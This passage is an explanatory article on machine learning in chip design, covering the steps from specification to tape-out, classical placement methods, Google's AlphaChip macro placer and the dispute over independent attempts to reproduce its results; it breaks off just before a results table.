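# AI in Chip Design and Hardware Automation

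## How a chip is designed and made

AI in chip design is the use of machine learning to help engineers design, check and manufacture computer chips. Engineers drew circuits and placed their parts by hand until the mid-1970s, when chips became too complex for that. Since then they have automated one step after another with electronic design automation (EDA), software for designing, checking and laying out chips. Machine learning adds to those tools and in places takes over work that engineers still did themselves. Some of the chips are accelerators, which are built for a narrow class of work, in this case mostly training or running AI models, so better design methods could also give AI better hardware.

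A chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, beneath several layers of metal wire. A large chip has billions of transistors. A handful of them make a logic gate, a circuit that combines ones and zeros by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Slightly larger circuits called registers store values and take in new ones at each tick of a clock signal. Signals travel from register to register through the gates in between, and much of chip design goes into making sure that they arrive before the next tick.

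A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to draw one at a time. Designers instead work through a series of increasingly concrete descriptions, and software tools do most of the translation from one to the next. The steps are much the same for student and commercial chips. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a convenient example, a chip that twenty students at the Technical University of Denmark designed together.

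### From specification to netlist

Engineers first turn the need for a chip into a specification of what it must do, how it connects to the outside world, and what targets it must meet for power, performance and area (PPA). These three standard measures of a finished design's quality are how much electricity it uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it covers. They conflict because, for example, a stronger version of a gate can switch faster but takes up more room and draws more power. If the specification is wrong or vague, every later step can go perfectly and still produce the wrong chip.

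Engineers use the specification to work out an architecture, a plan of the main blocks and how data moves between them. The Danish chip has two main parts. One contains a processor with its memories, a screen output and an accelerator for drawing 3D scenes; the other contains six small processors and a network that links them. Mistakes in the architecture are hard to fix later. For example, doubling the speed of an arithmetic unit gains nothing if the memory cannot supply numbers fast enough.

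Engineers then write each block as register-transfer level (RTL) code, a text description of a circuit's behaviour, clock cycle by clock cycle, usually in the language Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. A line might add one to a counter at each clock cycle if a certain input is 1. The code looks like ordinary software, which can mislead newcomers. A chip design lecturer interviewed for *Reasoning Across Scales* (Immidisetty and Turakhia, 2026) pointed out that a program runs one instruction after another, whereas gates all act independently. Verilog also has two kinds of assignment, one that takes effect at once and one that waits until the end of the time step. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) warn in *LLMs in Digital EDA* that a block with the wrong kind can pass simulation and still fail as hardware.

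Verification is checking, before manufacture, that a design does what its specification says. It takes the RTL code and the specification as inputs and produces a list of bugs. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They cannot test every input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs. Instead, they track coverage, the share of a design's code or intended behaviours that its tests have exercised. For some properties, they also use formal tools, which prove that a statement holds for all inputs. High coverage does not guarantee that a design is correct, since a test can exercise a line of code even if nothing checks the value it produces. A missed bug ends up in the silicon and may force a respin, a second manufacturing run to correct a flaw in the first. Youngman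 and colleagues put the cost of respins in the millions of dollars.

Logic synthesis turns RTL code into a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and the wires that join them. The synthesis tool takes the code, the engineers' timing targets and a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made logic components. A chip has millions of these cells. The tool converts the code into a generic network of logic, simplifies the network and picks cells to implement it. Some valid Verilog cannot be turned into gates, such as instructions written for simulation that wait ten nanoseconds or print a message. Other code goes through synthesis without an error but yields no components, so *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building collections of checked Verilog, passes a design on to its later checks only if synthesis produces at least one standard cell.

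With a netlist, engineers can estimate timing. A timing tool adds up the delays along the paths between registers and computes the timing slack, which Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) define in *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* as required time minus arrival time. Negative slack means that the signal misses its deadline. If the deadline is 1,000 picoseconds after the tick, and signals reach three registers after 950, 1,020 and 1,030 picoseconds, the slacks are +50, −20 and −30. The worst negative slack is −30, and the total negative slack is −50, because only the late signals count. The worst negative slack shows how much the engineers would have to lengthen the clock cycle if they could not repair the design, while the total gives a rough idea of how much repair is left. The wires have no lengths yet, so the delays are partly guesses.

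### From netlist to layout

Physical design gives every component in the netlist a position and every connection a path. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into floorplanning, power planning, placement, clock distribution and routing, and stresses how closely each step constrains the next. Engineers control the tools with scripts that set options such as how densely to pack the cells.

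Floorplanning fixes the chip's outline, the positions of its outside connections and the regions for its main blocks. Besides standard cells, a netlist usually contains macros, which are large ready-made blocks, such as memories, that a tool must place whole. The Danish students had to place 11 memories, and they also laid out some of their own subsystems separately and then used the finished pieces as macros. Macro placement is the step that decides where the macros go on the chip's surface. Its inputs are the netlist and the size of each block, and its output is a set of coordinates. Wires have to go round a badly placed macro, and too many of them may then need the same strip of the chip, which engineers call congestion. The voltage in the grid of power wires can also drop too far before it reaches some of the cells.

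Once the macros are in place, a tool places the standard cells in rows, without overlaps. Connected cells should be close together because long wires slow signals and waste power, but packing cells too tightly causes congestion.

To judge a placement properly, a tool has to route all the wires and analyse the result, which can take hours for a single candidate. Placement tools therefore rely on quick estimates. The most common is half-perimeter wirelength: draw the smallest upright rectangle around all the points that a wire must join, and add its width to its height. In symbols, this is

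(largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y),

and the tool adds up the figure for every wire. Take a wire that joins the points (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4). Its bounding box is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. A real wire, if it runs only horizontally and vertically, can match that figure by branching at (2,1). With more points the estimate can fall short. Four points at the corners of a square of side 1 have an estimate of 2, yet any such wire that joins them has a length of at least 3.

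Wirelength is often one part of a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality that a tool uses in place of the slow full calculation. The post-route result, which a full design tool measures after laying out all the wires, matters more. A layout with a good proxy cost can still have a poor post-route result. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) already noted in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* that the placement with the shortest estimated wires may be impossible to wire because too many wires crowd into one region.

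Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper introduced simulated annealing, one of the classical ways of placing components. The program starts from some arrangement, makes a random change, such as swapping two components, and recalculates the cost. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise it, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase and T is a number called the temperature, by analogy with the slow cooling of metal. A change that adds 2 to the cost is accepted about 82% of the time at a temperature of 10, about 14% of the time at 1, and practically never at 0.1. As the program lowers the temperature, it accepts worse arrangements less often. If it accepted only improvements, it would stop at the first arrangement that no single change could improve, even if a far better one existed. The researchers tried the method on 98 chips that shared a ten-by-ten grid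 inside an IBM computer. At high temperature, the chips moved about freely. As the temperature fell, chips with related functions gathered into groups, and near the end only small local rearrangements remained. The method is slow because it tries changes one at a time.

Analytical placement moves all the components together, as if physical forces acted on them. Wires pull connected components towards each other, and a second force spreads them out so that they don't pile up. Zhang and Sapatnekar (2025) describe the version behind most of today's advanced placement tools in *Accelerating Electrostatics-based Global Placement with Enhanced FFT Computation*. In this version, each component has an electric charge proportional to its area, and the charges repel. The program minimises W + λN, where W is the wirelength, N is the energy of the charges and λ sets the balance between them. At each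 step, it calculates which direction to move each component to lower this sum, then moves them all slightly. This calculation uses the rate at which the wirelength changes as a component moves. For half-perimeter wirelength, that rate jumps whenever a different point becomes outermost, so the program uses a smooth approximation. A last step removes the remaining overlaps and fits the cells into their rows. The method can handle millions of cells, but Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *BBOPlace-Bench*, a set of tests for placement methods, that it can get stuck in an arrangement that small shifts cannot improve. Some fast versions run on the processors and software used to train neural networks, but they are not AI because, as Zhang and Sapatnekar point out, they contain no trained model.

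After the cells are placed, a tool builds a branching network of wires and amplifying cells that delivers the clock tick to every register. The tick should arrive everywhere at nearly the same moment. If it does not, some signals have less time than planned to reach the next register, and others arrive so early that they overwrite a value before the register has stored it. Slowing the clock does not fix the second problem.

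Routing then gives each remaining wire an exact path through the metal layers. It takes a placed design and the factory's rules on wire width and spacing, and produces a complete layout. Where there is no room for a direct path, wires take detours, which lengthen them and delay their signals. Engineers or their tools respond with stronger cells, extra amplifiers or different paths, any of which may cause problems for a neighbouring wire. Sometimes the only remedy is to move a macro and repeat every step after macro placement.

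### From layout to working chip

Engineers run final checks before sending the design to the factory. One program checks the shapes against the factory's manufacturing rules, and another compares the layout with the netlist to find missing or accidental connections. A final timing analysis uses the actual wiring in the layout, and an equivalence check compares the logic before and after the tools transform it. A late correction can create a new violation elsewhere. A flawless layout of faulty RTL code will still pass all of these checks.

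Tape-out means sending the finished design to the factory. The Danish students' layout passed its checks, and they submitted it in May 2026. The factory turns the design file into patterns. It then builds the transistors and wires on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by repeatedly adding material, projecting a pattern with light and etching material away. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip. Dust, misalignment and small variations in the process spoil some copies, and the share that works is called the yield.

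Packaging attaches each separate chip to a carrier and connects it to the outside. Poor connections and trapped heat are the usual hazards. Factory tests apply prepared patterns of inputs to find defective copies. The design team then starts its own tests by checking power, clock and reset, and after that runs small programs on each part of the chip. Some problems at this point have little to do with the silicon. For example, Pezzarossa and colleagues mention a teaching chip whose signals use a lower voltage than standard equipment, so the test board needs converters. A team that noticed this only after manufacture would lose time. A fault in the silicon is worse because nobody can edit a finished chip, so the team either works around the fault in software or pays for a respin.

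### Three jobs for AI

AI can do three jobs in this process, and each needs its own kind of test.

AI can predict a slow design tool's result. *VeriLoC* (2025) presents a model that reads RTL code, estimates timing and congestion, and identifies the lines likely to cause trouble, long before a layout exists. People have long wanted such forecasts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected methods that account for later stages to become more valuable as designs grew. Engineers can easily check a prediction against the slow tool's result, but the prediction improves a chip only if someone acts on it, and it may be far off for a design unlike those in the training data.

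Search programs try many candidates, such as macro positions, cell sizes or design tool settings, and use the scores of earlier ones to choose what to try next. AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning method for macro placement, works this way, as do commercial products that tune tool settings. The score is the weak point, because a search that minimises a proxy cost may find layouts that score well but turn out worse than expected after routing. A fair test therefore compares post-route results with those of a strong existing method, called the baseline, and gives both methods similar computing resources.

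Language models make it possible to automate a third kind of work, which is writing code and operating design tools as engineers do. A model can draft RTL code, testbenches and tool scripts. An agent can go further, because it is a language model that plans steps, runs tools and acts on their results. The agent that Li and colleagues built sends commands to a commercial layout tool, reads its logs and adjusts the settings. Youngman and colleagues argue that language models best suit the early stages, where most of the work is text, and that in layout they are largely confined to scripts and reports because geometry is hard to express as a sequence of words. The main risk is output that is plausible but wrong, so the checks at the next step are important. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, a survey of such agents, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) add that even a correct netlist can fail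 if it is passed on with an outdated file of timing constraints.

A single product may do all three jobs, which makes it harder to tell where any gain came from. Good evidence is also scarce. Youngman and colleagues report that hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code collections, partly because companies keep their designs secret. Commercial tools need licences, and factories' technical data often come with confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can seldom repeat a company's experiment. Companies also normally design each chip only once, rather than repeating the work without AI to see what difference it made.

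## Google's reinforcement learning experiment in chip placement

The best-known company experiment in AI chip design is Google's work on macro placement. In *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) announced a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The two, who later founded the chip design company Ricursive, published an improved version with colleagues in *Nature* the next year. That paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to those of human engineers on every key measure. By then, Google had used the method on a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator the company designs for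 its own data centres. Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024.

AlphaChip works on one block of a chip at a time. A large chip has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and network interfaces. Each block in Google's main comparison contained up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Engineers normally place the macros by hand in a commercial tool and wait up to 72 hours for it to evaluate the result. They may repeat this for months.

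### How AlphaChip places macros

The program first shrinks the problem by dividing the block's surface into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns, averaging about 30 of each. A macro's centre can go only at the centre of a grid cell. A partitioning program called hMETIS then groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few connections as it can. There are still too many arrangements to try them all. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 ways.

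Next, the program turns the netlist into a graph whose nodes are the macros and clusters. It links two nodes if a signal can get from one to the other through at most four registers. A link with no registers has a weight of 1, and each register halves the weight, so that closely connected parts count most.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. AlphaChip uses a graph neural network, which is designed for data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them. It represents each node with 32 numbers, initially calculated from the node's type, size and position. In each round, the network computes new numbers for every link from the two nodes at its ends, then gives every node the average of its links' numbers. After a few rounds, a macro's numbers also carry information about components several links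 away. The researchers developed this network on an easier task, predicting the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 placements from five TPU blocks.

A second network, called the policy, chooses the positions. It takes the output of the graph network, along with data about the block and the next macro, and gives every grid cell a probability. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or push the density of any part of the grid above 60%. It then picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by the probabilities, and puts the macro there. The largest macros go first because they would be the hardest to fit in later.

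When all the macros are in place, a force-directed method, which is a simple form of analytical placement, positions the clusters of standard cells. The program can then calculate the proxy cost:

proxy cost = W + λC + γD

Here W is the half-perimeter wirelength, scaled to a convenient size. C is the average congestion in the most congested tenth of the grid cells, and D measures how densely components fill the grid. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density matter compared with wirelength, and the researchers give both as 0.01. For example, a hypothetical layout with W = 0.10, C = 0.90 and D = 0.50 has a proxy cost of 0.10 + 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.114. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, −0.114 in this case, so a higher reward means a lower proxy cost. Raising λ reduces congestion but lengthens the wires. When the researchers varied λ on one block, they got the best compromise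 at 0.1.

Using a commercial tool to compute the reward for each placement would be too slow, because the policy needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from.

### How the policy improves

The program gets no reward until it has placed the last macro, which makes it hard to tell which earlier choices were good. A third network, the value network, therefore estimates the final reward from an unfinished layout. A choice that leads to a better result than this estimate has a positive advantage, and the program becomes more likely to make similar choices in future. If the result is worse, the program becomes less likely to make them.

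The size of each adjustment matters too, since one lucky layout should not overturn everything the policy has learned. AlphaChip uses a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

A is the advantage of a choice. The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's. "Clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2, and the old policy had a 10% probability of putting a macro in a certain cell, a placement that turned out well. Raising the probability to 12% increases the score, but raising it further in that update adds nothing.

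Mirhoseini and colleagues stressed pre-training, in which the policy trains on other blocks before the one it has to place. They pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks and then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training, on each new block. The policy could instead start with random weights and train only on the block it has to place, much as simulated annealing starts afresh on every design. The hope is that pre-training can help it learn placement patterns that work on most blocks. For example, without any fine-tuning, the pre-trained policy left room for standard cells in the middle of the Ariane processor core, an open-source design it had not trained on. A policy trained from scratch took many hours to arrive at the same arrangement.

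Pre-training saved time in the researchers' experiments. On Ariane, fine-tuning a pre-trained policy reached a good layout score more than 30 hours sooner than training from scratch. On four TPU blocks and Ariane, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better layouts than 24 hours of training from scratch. Pre-training on 20 blocks worked better than on five, and five worked better than two. With only two, the policy soon became too specialised and got worse at placing a block it had not trained on.

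All these comparisons use the proxy cost, though. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the *Nature* paper does not show that pre-training improves the timing, power or area that a commercial tool measures. This matters because pre-training is the main difference between AlphaChip and earlier search methods. If pre-training mostly saves time, a user willing to wait could get similar layouts without it.

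### The five-block comparison

The paper's main results come from five TPU blocks that the researchers had kept out of pre-training. They compared AlphaChip with human engineers and with RePlAce, an academic analytical placement program. For each block, they fixed the macros where AlphaChip or RePlAce had put them, and a commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the result. The human layouts were the ones Google had used in the previous TPU. Lower is better in every column of the table, and slack is given as the amount by which signals are late.

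| Block | Method | Worst slack (ps) | Total slack (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 1.693 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 |
| 1 | Human | 136 | 47.6 | 1.681 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | AlphaChip | 84 | 23.3 | 1.682 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 0.786 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 |
| 2 | Human | 75 | 98.1 | 0.830 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 |
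| 2 | AlphaChip | 59 | 170.0 | 0.695 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | RePlAce | 193 | 3.9 | 0.867 | 1.36 | 18.84 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Human | 18 | 0.2 | 0.870 | 1.42 | 20.74 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AlphaChip | 11 | 2.2 | 0.868 | 1.38 | 20.80 | 0.04 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 58 | 11.2 | 0.944 | 2.21 | 27.37 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Human | 58 | 17.9 | 0.948 | 2.17 | 29.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | AlphaChip | 52 | 0.7 | 0.943 | 2.21 | 28.50 | 0.03 |
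| 5 | RePlAce | 156 | 254.6 | 1.477 | 3.24 | 31.83 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Human | 107 | 97.2 | 1.481 | 3.23 | 37.99 | 0.00 |
| 5 | AlphaChip | 68 | 141.0 | 1.472 | 3.28 | 36.59 | 0.01 |

AlphaChip's worst slack was the best on all five blocks, but its other results were mixed compared with the human layouts. Total slack was better on Blocks 1 and 4 but worse on Blocks 2, 3 and 5. Power was lower on three blocks and slightly higher on two. Wires were shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two, and horizontal congestion was higher on four.

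It is hard to name a winner on Block 2. AlphaChip's layout had a worst slack of 59 picoseconds, compared with 75 for the human layout, but its total slack was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98. With no signal more than 59 picoseconds late, AlphaChip's total requires at least about 2,880 late signals, while the human layout's total requires at least about 1,300. AlphaChip therefore probably left more late paths to repair, though none was as late as the worst one in the human layout. Its layout was also 16% smaller and used 12% less power, which may be connected to the higher total slack, since chip designers usually have to trade off speed, area and power. On the other four blocks, the two layouts' areas were within 1% of each other.

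Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing and congestion as limits to meet, and area, power and wirelength as quantities to minimise. Their rule of thumb is that engineers cannot fix a layout later if its worst slack is considerably above 150 picoseconds or its congestion is above 1%. RePlAce's layouts failed this test on Blocks 1, 2 and 3, while the human and AlphaChip layouts passed on all five. These results support the conclusion that AlphaChip produced usable layouts about as good as the human ones on these blocks, which is a more modest conclusion than the overall claim of superiority.

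The case against RePlAce is less clear. It ran in under an hour on a single ordinary processor and produced the shortest wires on Blocks 3, 4 and 5. On Block 5, AlphaChip's wires were 15% longer. The researchers gave RePlAce clustered cells and a density setting that improved its results, but they left its timing-driven option off, and the largest gaps in the table are in timing.

There is also some doubt about the human figures, which the TPU design team supplied, possibly using a slightly different version of the commercial tool. Engineers have little reason to keep improving a block once it meets their targets, so their finished layout may not be the best they could have made. All of the figures were measured after the commercial tool had planned roughly where the wires would go but before it had given each one an exact path, so they are not full post-route results.

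The *Nature* paper also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing on the same five blocks. The researchers ran annealing for 18 hours with 80 combinations of settings and random starting points, and reported the best results. The annealing layouts still averaged 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, as measured by the proxy. Other researchers later questioned whether this version of annealing was strong enough.

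### What the six hours leave out

The "under six hours" figure covers only fine-tuning on a new block. Pre-training took another 48 hours. Fine-tuning ran on 16 workers, each with ten ordinary processors and one graphics processor (GPU), a chip well suited to neural networks. The researchers count a GPU as ten ordinary processors, so six hours of fine-tuning amounts to 1,920 processor-hours. By the same count, pre-training on 20 workers took 19,200 processor-hours. Google can reuse the pre-trained model on many blocks and several chips. A company that designs one chip every few years would reuse it less, and may not have 20 suitable blocks to train on.

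The figure also excludes the work before and after macro placement. In the first production run, Google added simulated annealing, mostly to flip macros into better orientations, and the whole process took eight hours on average. A simpler routine later did that job in minutes. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells, and another company handled clock distribution, detailed routing and further timing repairs.

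The months that human designers take include many rounds of placing, waiting for the tool and revising, and sometimes asking colleagues to change the RTL code. For one block that the paper illustrates, the manual work took several weeks. Comparing six hours with months therefore compares a program's running time with a project's calendar time. The program may still save a lot of work, and Mirhoseini and colleagues expected it to save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation, but they did not measure how much earlier a TPU could go to the factory.

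### The code and the addendum

Google began releasing the code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a separate Google team reproduced the *Nature* results with the original code, then wrote its own version, reproduced the results again and published that version. Outsiders could run the method on their own designs, but they could not repeat the five-block comparison because Google did not release the TPU blocks.

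Cheng and colleagues found that the released program links only directly connected components, whereas the published paper describes links that pass through up to four registers. Two important parts, the proxy cost calculation and the force-directed placement, were released as compiled programs without readable source code.

The paper's account of clustering omitted one step. Before AlphaChip ran, Google had used a rough placement from an earlier design step to even out the sizes of the cell clusters, which raised the question of whether AlphaChip was benefiting from another tool's work. Goldie and colleagues answer that the policy is never given those positions, and that Google has since stopped using the rough placement. When they tested a block from a later TPU without it, wirelength was 0.8% lower and total slack about 5% worse. This suggests that the rough placement made little difference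 there, though one block is limited evidence.

In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note saying it was investigating the paper, and started a second peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which the original researchers gave more detail on the method and its use. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the method's new name and the release of a pre-trained policy. Goldie and colleagues regard the outcome as a vindication. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher and one of the method's main critics, told *Communications of the ACM* that some of the paper's deficiencies remained.

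The pre-trained policy let researchers test fine-tuning without access to Google's training blocks. However, Cheng and colleagues wrote in a later update that the data and code behind the paper were still not fully available in November 2025.

### Use in Google's chips and elsewhere

Google's other main argument is that its engineers build chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues list the numbers of layouts, each for one block:

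| Chip | Date given | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth TPU generation | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose data centre processor | March 2024 | 7 |

The dates for the three TPUs are tape-out dates. Goldie and colleagues add that AlphaChip's share of the blocks and its lead over human engineers grew with each of these TPUs. The latest deployment statement is in Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, which credits AlphaChip with "superior layouts for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood". Ironwood came after Trillium, and Google followed it with an eighth generation in April 2026. Vahdat (2026) describes additions to that generation in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

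The chip company MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips, according to Google DeepMind. The technology news site The Decoder gives MediaTek's Dimensity phone chips as an example. In a comment quoted by Google DeepMind, MediaTek said it combined the technique with "the industry's best practices", so it is not possible to tell from the finished chips how much AlphaChip contributed.

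Production use is still meaningful evidence. A bad TPU layout would hurt Google far more than an embarrassing research paper, and Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts had better measurements than human ones. The team was unlikely to accept layouts that failed its checks. But it would also accept a layout that was good enough and saved an engineer some weeks, so its decision is weak evidence about whether a well-tuned commercial tool or a longer run of simulated annealing would have done as well.

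### What experiments on unreleased designs can show

Private designs have advantages for research. Google's blocks had the size, manufacturing process and awkward constraints of a current commercial chip, and its engineers knew what a usable layout looked like. A company can also run careful comparisons in private. Goldie and colleagues describe one from May 2020 that used 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. It also produced the best layout more often than the human engineers did.

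This is better evidence of AlphaChip's quality than the five-block comparison, because it covers more blocks and the judges could not favour a method. Slides from Open-Source EDA Birds of a Feather, a meeting on open chip design tools, show similar results for 37 blocks of the TPU v5, with AlphaChip better than human experts on 26, equal on seven and worse on four. These results make it likely that AlphaChip was useful to Google on the kind of block it was trained for.

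The private tests are much weaker evidence that the method is the best available. An outsider cannot check how the researchers chose the blocks, how well they tuned the commercial tools or how large the differences were, since a win by 1% counts the same as a win by 20%. Goldie and colleagues say that Google could not have published the details because the tool vendors' standard licences forbid public comparisons. The tests also cannot show whether a policy trained on TPU blocks would help with another company's designs, which may be quite different.

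Releasing a few of the blocks would settle some of these questions, but they are trade secrets. Public designs are an imperfect substitute. Manufacturing processes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and Google's test blocks were for processes below 7 nanometres. In 2024, Goldie and colleagues knew of no open test designs for the most advanced processes. Fully open designs were typically for 28, 45 or 130 nanometres, where congestion and other layout problems can be quite different.

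## Independent attempts to reproduce Google's placement result

Outsiders cannot repeat Google's five-block comparison because the TPU blocks are secret, but they can test whether AlphaChip beats older methods on public designs. A group inside Google and another at the University of California, San Diego each compared it with simulated annealing. Both concluded that annealing, properly set up, usually does better. AlphaChip's developers reject both studies. Several of their objections to the San Diego study were sound, and the San Diego group has since redone its experiments to address them.

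### Stronger Baselines

The first challenge came from Google's own staff. *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, by Bae, Yazdanbakhsh, Kim, Chatterjee and colleagues, leaked in 2022 after Google had declined to publish it. They were concerned that AlphaChip had beaten a weak version of simulated annealing. The version in the *Nature* paper could swap, shift or mirror macros. According to Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the group added two more kinds of move and a simple rule for the starting arrangement, then gave AlphaChip and simulated annealing equal computing resources.

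The comparison covered 20 TPU blocks and 17 public designs based on IBM circuits. Markov reports that annealing typically reached a better proxy cost in less time, and that pre-training made little difference. On the public designs, AlphaChip's wirelength was about 20% longer. One possible reason is that AlphaChip can put macros only at the centres of grid cells. In one design with many small macros, this pushed the macros apart, and the wires came out 60% longer than those of RePlAce, an academic placement program.

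Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee at Google reviewed the manuscript in early 2022 and found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that made AlphaChip do much better than the manuscript reported and beat its improved annealing. Outsiders cannot tell which side ran AlphaChip properly, because the TPU blocks are private and the manuscript's annealing code is unpublished, but the manuscript describes its annealing method well enough for others to rebuild it.

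### The 2023 assessment and five objections

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UC San Diego tried to reproduce Google's result in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, presented at a chip design conference in March 2023. They reverse-engineered the two parts of AlphaChip that Google had released only as compiled programs and wrote their own versions. Their main tests used three open designs: the Ariane processor core (133 macros), the four-core BlackParrot processor (220 macros), and MemPool Group, part of a processor with many small cores (324 macros). They found that human experts and simulated annealing produced better layouts than AlphaChip in most cases.

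Goldie and colleagues replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not run the method published in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the study with changes that answer most of the objections. They published the updated assessment in *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design of Integrated Circuits and Systems* and revised the public version in March 2026.

| Objection | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
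|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch on each design | Also fine-tuned Google's released checkpoint |
| Too little computing | 26 data collectors, 8 GPUs | 256 data collectors, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations, with repeats after failures |
| Unrepresentative designs | 45 nm and 12 nm processes | 7 nm designs added |
| No peer review | Invited conference paper | Peer-reviewed journal article |

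The most serious objection was that the 2023 test left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. The San Diego group had said in 2023 that it could not repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code for it. Goldie and colleagues counter that the public program always allowed pre-training, which only means running it on several designs. Anyone could have pre-trained AlphaChip on other designs, but nobody outside Google could have repeated the training behind the *Nature* results. In August 2024, Google released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network after training on 20 TPU blocks, so others could start from a network that Google had pre-trained.

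A data collector is a process that builds trial layouts for the policy to learn from. The updated assessment still used half as many collectors and GPUs as the *Nature* experiments, which had 512 collectors and 16 GPUs. Cheng and colleagues defend this with a later paper by Google researchers, which recommends an eight-GPU setup and treats extra collectors as a way to speed up training rather than improve its results. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs produce better layouts, but its experiments used at most eight. The San Diego setup was good enough to match Google's results on the one test design that Google has published, a 7 nm version of Ariane. The San Diego runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761 with the checkpoint and 0.772 without it, compared with 0.787 for Google's own reference run.

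Training has converged when more of it no longer improves the result. Goldie and colleagues examined the training records for four of the 2023 runs and found that two had gone wrong partway through and two were still improving when they stopped. Even with the longer training, some runs in the updated assessment never converged. Cheng and colleagues also found that, of two runs with the same design, machine and random starting number, one could converge and the other fail. A chip company could work around this by running the program several times, at extra cost.

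The objection about old manufacturing processes has a physical basis. Below about 10 nm, factories often have to print a layer in several exposures, which can make congestion a problem at lower densities. The updated assessment includes Google's 7 nm Ariane, enlarged versions of it, and all three open designs in ASAP7, an academic 7 nm kit. But Cheng and colleagues used the same proxy cost weights for every process, although Goldie and colleagues had suggested that older processes might need different ones.

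### A stronger form of annealing

The San Diego group also improved simulated annealing, AlphaChip's main rival, by adding a 1994 scheme called "go with the winners". Ordinary parallel annealing runs many separate searches and keeps the best final layout, so most of the computation goes into searches that are already behind. Cheng and colleagues' program runs 80 searches at once and pauses them nine times at regular intervals. At each pause, it ranks the layouts by proxy cost and replaces all but the best eight with copies of those eight. The searches then continue separately, and the copies soon differ again because each search makes random changes.

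The new version needed 80 processor threads instead of 320. On the three 45 nm designs, its proxy cost was on average 9% lower than the 2023 version's, and up to 26% lower, though it was higher on one. Each run took under 12 hours on a single server.

### What the updated assessment found

The main comparison covers nine cases, with three designs each tested in three manufacturing processes. For each set of macro positions, a commercial tool from Cadence placed the standard cells, built the clock network and routed all the wires. The comparison therefore uses full post-route results, which the *Nature* paper did not give.

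The table, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' figures, compares three methods with AlphaChip fine-tuned from Google's checkpoint. AlphaChip's result is set to 1.00 in every case, and lower is better. "Commercial" is Cadence's macro placer, and "slack" is the total amount by which signals are late.

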